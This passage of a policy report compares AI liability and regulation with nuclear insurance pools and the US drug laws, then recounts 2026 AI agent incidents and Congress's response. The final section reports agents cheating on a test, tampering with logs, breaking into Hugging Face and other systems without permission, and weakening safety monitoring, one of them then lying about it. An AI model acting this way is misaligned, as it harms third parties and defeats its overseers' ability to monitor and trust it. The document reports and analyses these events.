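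American plants have become safer since 1979, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement is due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits INPO along with a strong regulator, a better safety culture and a change in how the NRC uses risk estimates. The blogger Jack Devanney calls INPO a bloated monopoly controlled by the big power companies, which he says don't want to help new competitors and never weigh safety against cost. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, its co-chairman Bill Reilly wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). INPO has always had the NRC behind it, so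 its record is weak evidence of how well an industry would inspect itself without a regulator.

### Whether AI developers need the same bargain

Frontier developers already build and release models without any cap on their liability. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that losses might exceed what insurers could cover, and still filed to go public. Some developers have little to lose besides their AI business, so a liability cap is worth less to them than it was to General Electric in 1957. Google and Meta are closer to General Electric's position, because a large enough judgment over a model could also take their advertising businesses, but they still build and release models.

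Congress therefore has less to offer AI developers than it had to offer the nuclear industry. Nuclear companies accepted compulsory insurance, and later a shared pool, because they wanted something only Congress could give them. The most obvious equivalent for AI is pre-emption of state laws, which developers and their investors have spent heavily to pursue. Congress might offer it in return for pooled liability, but it is unclear whether developers would accept, because they have been trying to get pre-emption without giving anything in return.

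The demand could also come from AI developers' customers. As insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies, a hospital or power company that relies on another company's model may face losses it can't insure, as reactor suppliers once did. The Price-Anderson Act protected those suppliers by directing victims' claims to the reactor's operator. An AI law that directed claims to the developer would appeal to many more businesses than a cap on developers' liability would, and those businesses already have lobbyists.

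### Shared liability among AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, took the idea from state insurance guaranty funds. When an insurer fails, the fund in each state bills the surviving insurers and uses the money to pay the failed company's customers.

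The design differs from the nuclear one in two main ways. Reactor owners split the second layer equally, regardless of who is at fault. Under Friedman's preferred rule, the developer at fault must first pay everything it can, and the others then pay in proportion to how risky they are. He also doesn't include a cap like the nuclear system's $16.3 billion.

Suppose five developers each have $50 billion that a court could seize, and one of them causes $150 billion of damage. It pays its $50 billion and fails. If the other four are equally risky, they split the remaining $100 billion evenly, paying $25 billion each. If each developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing such an accident, each expects to lose $50 million a year from its own accidents and $100 million a year from its rivals'. Today, developers expect to lose almost nothing from rivals' accidents, apart from any damage to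 the industry's reputation.

Friedman hopes that developers with this much at stake would press each other to be careful, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and set up a mutual insurer with lower premiums for safer members. He also expects them to share tools for controlling AI systems. A developer that invents such a tool can't easily profit from it because others can copy it, but under shared liability it gains whenever a rival uses the tool.

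The most familiar objection is moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay. But a bankruptcy might hand a company's staff and models to somebody less careful, so he also considers triggers short of bankruptcy, where the rivals' money could be a loan that the developer must repay. He adds that judgment-proof developers already take risks at the public's expense, and he would rather the cost fell on their rivals, who can watch them.

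His formula for sharing the cost is weaker. It would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which reflect how big a developer is, not how careful it is. A company that doubled its safety testing would owe just as much as before. The formula would need to count safety practices, which somebody would have to inspect.

Having so few developers makes it easier for them to organise but increases what each would owe after an accident. Five companies can watch each other more easily than the owners of 95 reactors spread across the country can. Each also has a larger share of the benefit, which is when Olson expected groups to organise. But while 95 reactors can share $9.5 billion at $100 million each, four surviving developers would owe nearly $2.4 billion each. In the $150 billion example, each survivor loses half of what it has, and a second accident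 could bankrupt them. A careful small developer could therefore go bankrupt because of a reckless large one.

Rivalry between AI developers is a harder problem. Most of the power companies that founded INPO sold electricity in their own territories and had no reason to hide how they ran their reactors from each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely. An inspector from a rival would learn trade secrets and might find faults in order to delay a release. Friedman points out that large American law firms compete hard and still insure each other through mutuals. But law firms can do that without revealing how they win cases, while a useful inspection of a frontier model would have to look at how the developer built it. Developers could hire outside inspectors under strict secrecy, as companies do with auditors.

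Antitrust law makes cooperation even riskier. If five competitors agree not to release a certain kind of model until it passes a test, customers have less choice and may pay more, and competition authorities look for agreements with such effects. Friedman thinks courts would accept genuine safety agreements but suggests an explicit legal exemption to remove doubt. An exemption would also protect agreements whose real purpose was to keep out a newcomer, and Devanney's complaint about INPO suggests that this worry is realistic. Requiring a public agency to approve each agreement would reduce the danger, but the agency would need staff who understood the technology.

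The scheme also depends on courts finding someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Nuclear victims need only show that the radiation harmed them. But if a terrorist used three companies' chatbots and a textbook to make a virus, lawyers could argue for years over whether any developer had caused the deaths, and the other developers would owe nothing until the dispute was resolved.

No pool could cover the largest losses. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers with $50 billion each could pay 1.6 per cent of that. They could pay the $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina twice, so shared liability would matter most for disasters of roughly that size.

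Shared liability would still strengthen the incentive to prevent worse accidents, though not by enough. In the invented example, the five firms together had a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If any of them caused it, all five would lose everything, so a rule that removed a tenth of the danger would save each firm an average of $5 million a year, instead of $1 million under ordinary liability. Complying would still cost each firm $20 million a year. The rule would pay for itself only if each firm had at least $200 billion to lose, down from $1 trillion under ordinary liability.

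Developers' stock market wealth would be unreliable backing for such a pool. After a nuclear accident, other power companies can usually keep selling electricity, and they have years to pay. After an AI catastrophe, investors might sell shares in every AI company within days, leaving the surviving companies with much less to contribute.

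## American drug laws after two poisonings

Nuclear power companies set up their inspection institute only after the accident at Three Mile Island. Legislators often wait for a disaster too, and the usual American examples are the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Reformers had pushed each bill for years, and Congress passed each one within a year of the news that a medicine had killed patients or harmed unborn children.

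### What makes an event a focusing event

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon explained such timing with three "streams" that mostly run separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often long before anybody asks for them. Political changes, such as a shift in the public mood or a new president, make officials willing to act. A law becomes likely when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called an open policy window. The window may close within months, so somebody has to be ready to use it, usually a policy entrepreneur of the kind Wilson described.

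Problems often need a push before officials notice them. Kingdon thought the push could come from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a politician's own experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad, and defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or points to greater harm to come, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, which gives the government and the industry little chance to settle the matter quietly.

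Kingdon's theory is easy to fit to any law after the fact, since a law that passed must have had a proposal and enough votes behind it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that the theory also struggles to explain why policy on many subjects stays unchanged for decades. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an answer in 1993, arguing that a small circle often controls how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it, and that policy changes in a burst when that circle loses control.

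### A drug bill that stalled

Before 1938, American companies could legally sell a medicine without testing it. The federal law of 1906 punished false labels, but when a label promised a cure, prosecutors also had to prove fraud. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed. A diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die, yet its producer was acquitted.

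In the spring of 1933, David Cavers, a law professor, helped officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor, introduced it that June without having read all of it, as he later admitted. The opposition was unusually broad. Nearly every congressman had food, drug or cosmetic businesses in his district. Newspapers feared losing advertising revenue, and The New York Times apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

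Each opponent had its own objection. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overturn limits on insecticide residue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which policed advertising but could do little more than order offenders to stop, lobbied against giving that job to the FDA. In June 1936 the House sided with the FTC by 190 votes to 70, and the bill failed in that Congress.

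FDA officials and national women's organisations did most of the work of supporting the bill. The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibition of dangerous and worthless products, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". President Roosevelt approved of the bill but gave it little help. Cavers seldom doubted that some law would pass. The industry wanted one narrow enough to tolerate that the public would still accept as adequate.

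### What the elixir deaths added

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The FDA set nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to tracing the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could legally seize the product only because Massengill had sold it as an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and the sale would have been lawful if the company had called it a "solution".

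Cavers thought the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. Those bills would have made the elixir easier to seize, but they did not require a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters' task had been to revise the old law within the existing system, in which the FDA acted mainly after a violation. In 1938, Cavers judged from the bill's troubles in Congress that a full licensing system would not have been politically feasible. Before the end of 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill that required the government to find a new drug safe before a company could sell it. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. A similar clause went into the main bill, which Roosevelt signed that June. A company now had to submit its safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods, and could start selling after 60 days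 unless the government objected.

The disaster did much less to help the rest of the bill. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress left control of advertising with the FTC. In June the House accepted a clause for the apple growers that the secretary of agriculture considered worse than keeping the old law, though negotiators from the two houses later softened it.

Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, observe that scholars now routinely trace new regulation to tragedies. In the usual account, a dramatic event arouses the public and politicians respond. This account competes with the theory that industries capture their regulators. The 1938 law fits the tragedy account only partly. Cavers reports that the general public hardly knew about the bill, and that consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask about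 its progress five months after it became law.

The deaths seem to have moved people who already had a stake. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, immediately used them to call for a stronger law. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter, describes officials citing the deaths to argue for checks before sale. The American Medical Association had complained about the powers the 1933 bill gave the government. In 1937 its laboratory identified the poison, and in 1938 its journal attacked the apple growers' clause. Mothers of the victims wrote to Roosevelt, and women's organisations supported the strongest possible bill, according to the American Council on Science and Health.

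### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. His bill aimed to lower prices and would also have required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that their drugs worked. He lacked the votes to pass it. Morton Mintz, a Washington Post reporter at the time, recalls in Nieman Reports that Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill in the early summer of 1962, at a meeting they kept secret from him.

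By then thalidomide, a sedative that companies had sold in Europe since about 1957, had left thousands of babies without fully formed arms or legs. It never went on sale in the United States, largely because of Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA in August 1960 as one of about a dozen doctors reviewing new drugs. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalls that her supervisors gave her the thalidomide application because a sleeping pill looked like an easy case for a beginner.

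Under the 1938 law the American applicant, Merrell, could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA found fault with its application. Kelsey and her colleagues kept finding gaps, so Merrell had to keep resubmitting. Many of its doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. She reasoned that a drug with that effect on adults might also harm a fetus exposed to it for months, and asked for evidence on its use throughout pregnancy, which Merrell did not have. The company pressed her to finish her review before Christmas, its best season for sedatives. On 30 November 1961 it told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug.

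The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats a former colleague's less flattering explanation of the delay. Under either explanation, Americans' protection depended a good deal on which reviewer happened to get the file.

Merrell had meanwhile given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for testing, and the FDA had known of only 30 or 40 of them. The agency eventually found about 17 affected births in the United States. In about half of those cases, the mothers had obtained the pills overseas. Mintz told Kelsey's story in the Post on 15 July 1962. Kelsey recalled that years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away". Congress passed the amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them that October.

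A disaster that happened mostly in Europe could do this because similar harm had nearly reached America, and Birkland's definition allows for such near misses. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had examined affected children in Germany, described them to a House committee. The list of 1,000 doctors showed how close the danger had come. The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 hurt no one, but it similarly raised Congress's interest in asteroids.

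The requirement to prove that a drug works is harder to explain. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the safety review created in 1938 had already kept it off the market. Kefauver's bill had contained the requirement before the scandal, and after July 1962 few senators would have wanted to defend a vote against a drug bill. Congress did respond to thalidomide with new controls on experimental drugs and a duty to get patients' consent, which Senator Jacob Javits added late. According to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress removed most of the price measures that had been Kefauver's main purpose.

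| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What reformers first wanted | Honest labels and advertising, safer products | Lower prices, proof that drugs work |
| What the disaster added | Safety review before sale | Control of drug trials, patients' consent |
| What reformers lost | FDA control of advertising | Most of the price measures |

### Why some disasters change the law

Dinitrophenol, another drug of the 1930s, killed and blinded people over several years, and Campbell complained in 1937 that it was still doing so. These deaths and injuries had not led Congress to require safety reviews, even though the food and drug bill was already before it and the same agency was pressing for the bill. The elixir, by contrast, killed more than 100 people within about two months, and a laboratory could identify the poison.

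Visible victims and a traceable cause probably mattered. It also mattered that Congress could add the new clause to a bill that had already been through years of hearings, and that the FDA had people who could draft the clause and inspectors who could enforce it.

Still, politics can stop an event from leading to a law. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill clean-ups. The Three Mile Island accident, whose effects were hard to see, had less concrete results because people had already taken sides on nuclear power. Even after Covid-19, Congress did not fund the White House's pandemic plan.

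Investigators might not be able to trace an AI disaster to its cause. If an AI agent attacked a power grid, they might be able to identify the model from its logs. But if a virus killed thousands of people, they could need years to establish whether a chatbot had helped to make it, and by then the chance to pass a law might be gone.

Writing rules before a crisis takes little time. Cavers and his colleagues finished the first draft in less than three months, and reformers could amend it after the deaths. But neither case suggests that reformers can foresee which rules they will need. The 1933 bill lacked the clause that the elixir made urgent, and the best-known requirement of 1962 would not have stopped thalidomide. Supporters of AI rules may do better with several clauses that can pass separately, such as one on testing before release and another on shutting a model down, than with a single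 bill.

Opponents can also prepare for a disaster. Industry lawyers wrote at least three rival drug bills between 1933 and 1935, and Cavers's group softened its own text partly because it feared Congress would pass one of them. A disaster in those years might have led Congress to pass an industry bill instead. An AI disaster could likewise help pass a federal law whose main effect was to cancel stricter state laws.

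### What the 1962 law may have cost

Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, according to a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, as reproduced by Stanford University. A new chemical entity is a drug built on a chemical that nobody had sold as a medicine before. Peltzman blamed the amendments for the fall. He concluded that few of the missing drugs would have been useless, so patients lost more by going without good drugs than they gained by avoiding bad ones.

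The fall could have had other causes. Thalidomide must have made companies and doctors more cautious, and the rule that drugs must work was meant to keep some off the market. But the missing drugs were probably not all minor ones. In sales data from the firm Intercontinental Medical Statistics, drugs launched in 1957–61 made up 20 per cent of prescription drug sales, against 8.6 per cent for those launched in 1962–66. New drugs' share of sales thus fell nearly as steeply as their number, which dropped by 60 per cent.

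Sales show what doctors prescribed, though, and without good trials doctors could not be sure which drugs worked. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a later reply to Peltzman, explains why companies might not run good trials without the FDA. Suppose one company spends $10 million on a rigorous trial and its rival spends $1 million on a poor one with a flattering result. If doctors cannot tell the two trials apart, the careful company has wasted $9 million, and before long nobody runs careful trials. The FDA prevents this by judging the trials itself. The paper acknowledges that the FDA can also demand too much, which raises the cost of research.

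FDA officials and economists attacked Peltzman's work at Senate hearings, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. According to a 1977 essay from the Cato Institute, there was no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approved drugs too easily or rejected them too readily. More recent evidence suggests that the answer varies with the rule. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought enormous net benefits. Easier rules for generic drugs discouraged innovation, but lower prices more than made up for that.

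Disasters draw attention to harmful drugs that were approved, but not to useful drugs that were delayed. An official who approves a harmful drug will face its victims, while patients who die because a drug was delayed rarely learn that it existed. An AI rule that held back a useful medical model would also have hidden victims, and no disaster would prompt Congress to loosen it.

### Regulating the last disaster

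A 2026 paper, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, calls both laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It argues that they made animal testing the standard for drug safety, even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most. Tests on rats and mice alone could therefore miss the danger of a similar drug.

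The criticism is fair of the animal tests but less fair of the 1938 law as a whole. The law required companies to show that any new drug was safe, and 22 years later that general duty gave Kelsey the power to refuse to approve thalidomide. Congress could have banned only diethylene glycol in medicines, which would have done nothing about thalidomide. An AI law written after a cyberattack would stay useful longer if it required developers to test for dangerous abilities in general than if it dealt only with that type of attack.

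### If the first event is the catastrophe

The elixir killed about 100 people, and Americans were able to change the law afterward. Waiting for an event to prompt a law is a much worse plan when the first event may be the catastrophe itself. In the hypothetical example, the disaster that kills a million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. Suppose that smaller AI accidents, each bad enough to count as a focusing event, have a 1-in-50 chance each year, and that one in four of them leads to a law. The yearly chance of an accident that leads to a law is then 1 in 200, five times that of the disaster, so the disaster would come first one time in six. If the smaller accidents had only a 1-in-250 chance, the disaster would come first half the time.

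Nobody knows the real rates, and they must differ between dangers. Terrorists trying to make a weapon with AI might fail several times first, and investigators could learn from those attempts. A deceptive AI system might cause a disaster without such warning. If the result were extinction, nobody would be left to pass a law. Laws against that kind of danger have to pass without a focusing event, as SB 53 did.

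Even after a timely warning, the law takes time to change. Congress changed it about eight months after the elixir deaths, and more than ten months after the German company withdrew thalidomide. Neither delay did much further harm, because inspectors could collect the bottles and pills door to door. They could not collect every copy of an AI model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

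## The 2026 AI agent incidents and Washington's response

Congress passed its drug laws after medicines had killed or maimed people, but the warning it got about AI in 2026 involved no known deaths. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Other disclosures followed. By early December, six companies had signed safety pledges, President Trump had set up a task force and members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. Congress had still not passed an AI safety law that was binding on frontier developers.

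### What the agents did

The best figures on the Hugging Face attack come from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Liu (2026) reported his 30 September testimony to a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700, or 7 per cent of all those launched, took part in the attack. According to Painter, the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. He described the break-in as an offshoot of that effort.

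Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so.

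The reported damage fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophe under California's SB 53. The public also learned of most cases months after they happened, and only when a company chose to publish them. A focusing event has more influence on policy when officials and the public learn of it at the same time, but in these cases the companies always knew first. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public.

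Even California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was hurt. Concealment that made a catastrophe more likely would also have triggered the duty to report, but OpenAI could dispute whether the concealment Painter described had done that.

### July and August: bills that were already waiting

Before the incidents, federal policy was voluntary. An executive order in June had set up federal reviews of new frontier models for developers that agreed to them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law of nearly 300 pages that would have barred states for three years from regulating AI development.

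On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported renewed calls for regulation. A day later, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter successor to their June draft. That draft came seven weeks before the admission, so the incident cannot have inspired the bill, but it gave the nearly finished bill a more receptive audience.

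The July version resembled the laws of California and Illinois, but it would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called this power unique. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish information about it and report serious incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have needed a published safety plan and a yearly independent audit. The bill would still have overridden state law, but only in three areas.

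House members from both parties also proposed a "kill switch" bill that month. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, noted that the Trump administration still argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive.

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presented a bill as a direct response to the statement. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, track how much of this research AI systems can do by themselves.

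House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### September: a resignation and an investigation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Two days later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee that later heard Painter, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models' safety and risks. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026),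 an Associated Press story, linked the senators' concern to both the break-in and Coxon's departure. Criticism from an insider may have mattered, because no senator had opened an inquiry in the seven weeks since OpenAI admitted to the attack.

Proposals then came quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own kill switch bill. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a bill they had written together. *AI panic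 sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) treated this as a rare case of the parties cooperating. In the House, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a similar appeal, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

None of these efforts produced a date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that some senators expected none of the bills to advance. The Associated Press noted that a Senate working group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards had led to little, and that a children's internet safety bill had stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties.

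Hawley's hearing on 30 September dealt mainly with who should pay for damage done by an agent. Hawley's own answer was "if you break it, you pay for it". He said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to appear. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing laws on negligence, product liability and deceptive business practices might already apply to OpenAI. But criminal law usually requires proof that somebody intended the act, which is hard to establish when an agent acted without orders. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under that rule OpenAI would probably still have owed nothing extra for the Hugging Face incident, since nobody was hurt and a site for sharing models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure.

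The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and has not asked for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. The group resembles the small coalitions that backed SB 1047 out of conviction, because it was not the company whose systems the agents had entered.

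### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build AI models, did not sign. Trump signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

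Under the accord, each company should have four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

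The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves room for Congress to eventually turn the measures into law.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). After it met the AI companies, the White House published deadlines for their commitments (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Nobody has set a deadline for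 the auditors to finish.

A company can meet the December deadline with either a lenient or a thorough auditor. If outsiders cannot tell the two audits apart, the company that hires the thorough auditor pays more for the same public credit, as drug companies that ran careful trials did before the FDA began to judge trials. The six signatories could narrow the gap between lenient and thorough audits by agreeing on a standard, but they would be setting the standard for their own inspection.

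The administration also seems to want a say before a model goes on sale. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, a developer now needs the government's agreement in practice to release its most advanced models. That goes well beyond the voluntary reviews of June, and beyond the accord, whose four layers are all run by the companies or by auditors they hire.

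The legal basis for this approval is weak. A developer that released a model without it would not violate the accord or the June order. It might still wait, because the government is a large customer and can make trouble for a company in many ways. An informal veto can work as long as a president chooses to use it, but the next president could drop it without asking Congress, and the current one could apply it more strictly to some companies than others.

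| Measure | Who must comply | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| June order on federal reviews of new models | Nobody, since the reviews are voluntary | No legal penalty |
| Accord and its deadlines | Nobody in law, though six companies have promised | No legal penalty in the accord |
| Order on the term "super intelligence" | Federal agencies | Does not concern developers |
| Existing law on hacking, negligence and deception | Everyone | Lawsuits or prosecution, though courts have yet to settle how the law treats agents |
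| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The three federal proposals | Nobody unless Congress passes them | None yet |

The accord might gain some force indirectly through laws against deceptive practices, which were on Ohm's list of existing laws. A regulator could try to use them against a company that broke a public promise. But a company could avoid that risk by promising little, and the published plans under SB 53 have the same weakness.

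### Three proposals in Congress

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in the autumn, and two rival proposals followed in early December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, who had published an outline on 19 November, released a draft text on 2 December. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
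|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
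| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet standards set by the government |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, with emergency orders to halt |
| New liability | None reported | None reported | Developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties |
| Start date | Not reported | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
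| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The government would test models before companies used them, even internally, which matters because the Hugging Face attack began in a company's own test. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties. By contrast, SB 1047, which the industry fought hard in 2024, would have left developers to write their own safety plans and hire their own auditors.

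The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its duties begin. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Hawley's subcommittee that frontier laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, or by about September 2028. If the Act became law in June 2027, most of its duties would begin in December 2028. Its limits on automated research might then take effect after that research had begun. Regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards, so a shorter delay would have drawbacks too.

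Between June and December, the proposals changed most in how they treated state law. The June draft would have barred all state rules on AI development for three years, and the July bill would have overridden them in three areas. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters of California praised the July bill for replacing fifty sets of state rules with uniform standards. None of the three December proposals overrides a stronger state law. Jacobs called hers "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state's safeguards.

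The change seems to have lost the bill Obernolte's sponsorship. He led the July bill, but his name is not on the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. The industry wants pre-emption more than anything else from Congress, and many Republicans want to grant it, so a bill without it gives both less reason to accept the rest.

### The new champions

In Wilson's account, a rule whose costs fall on a few and whose benefits are spread across many needs a political entrepreneur to take it up. The incidents gave several politicians a reason to do so. A hearing on rogue agents brings a senator attention now, while most work on rare disasters brings none before the next election. Hawley could question witnesses about a named company and a particular week in July, whereas the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent were hypothetical.

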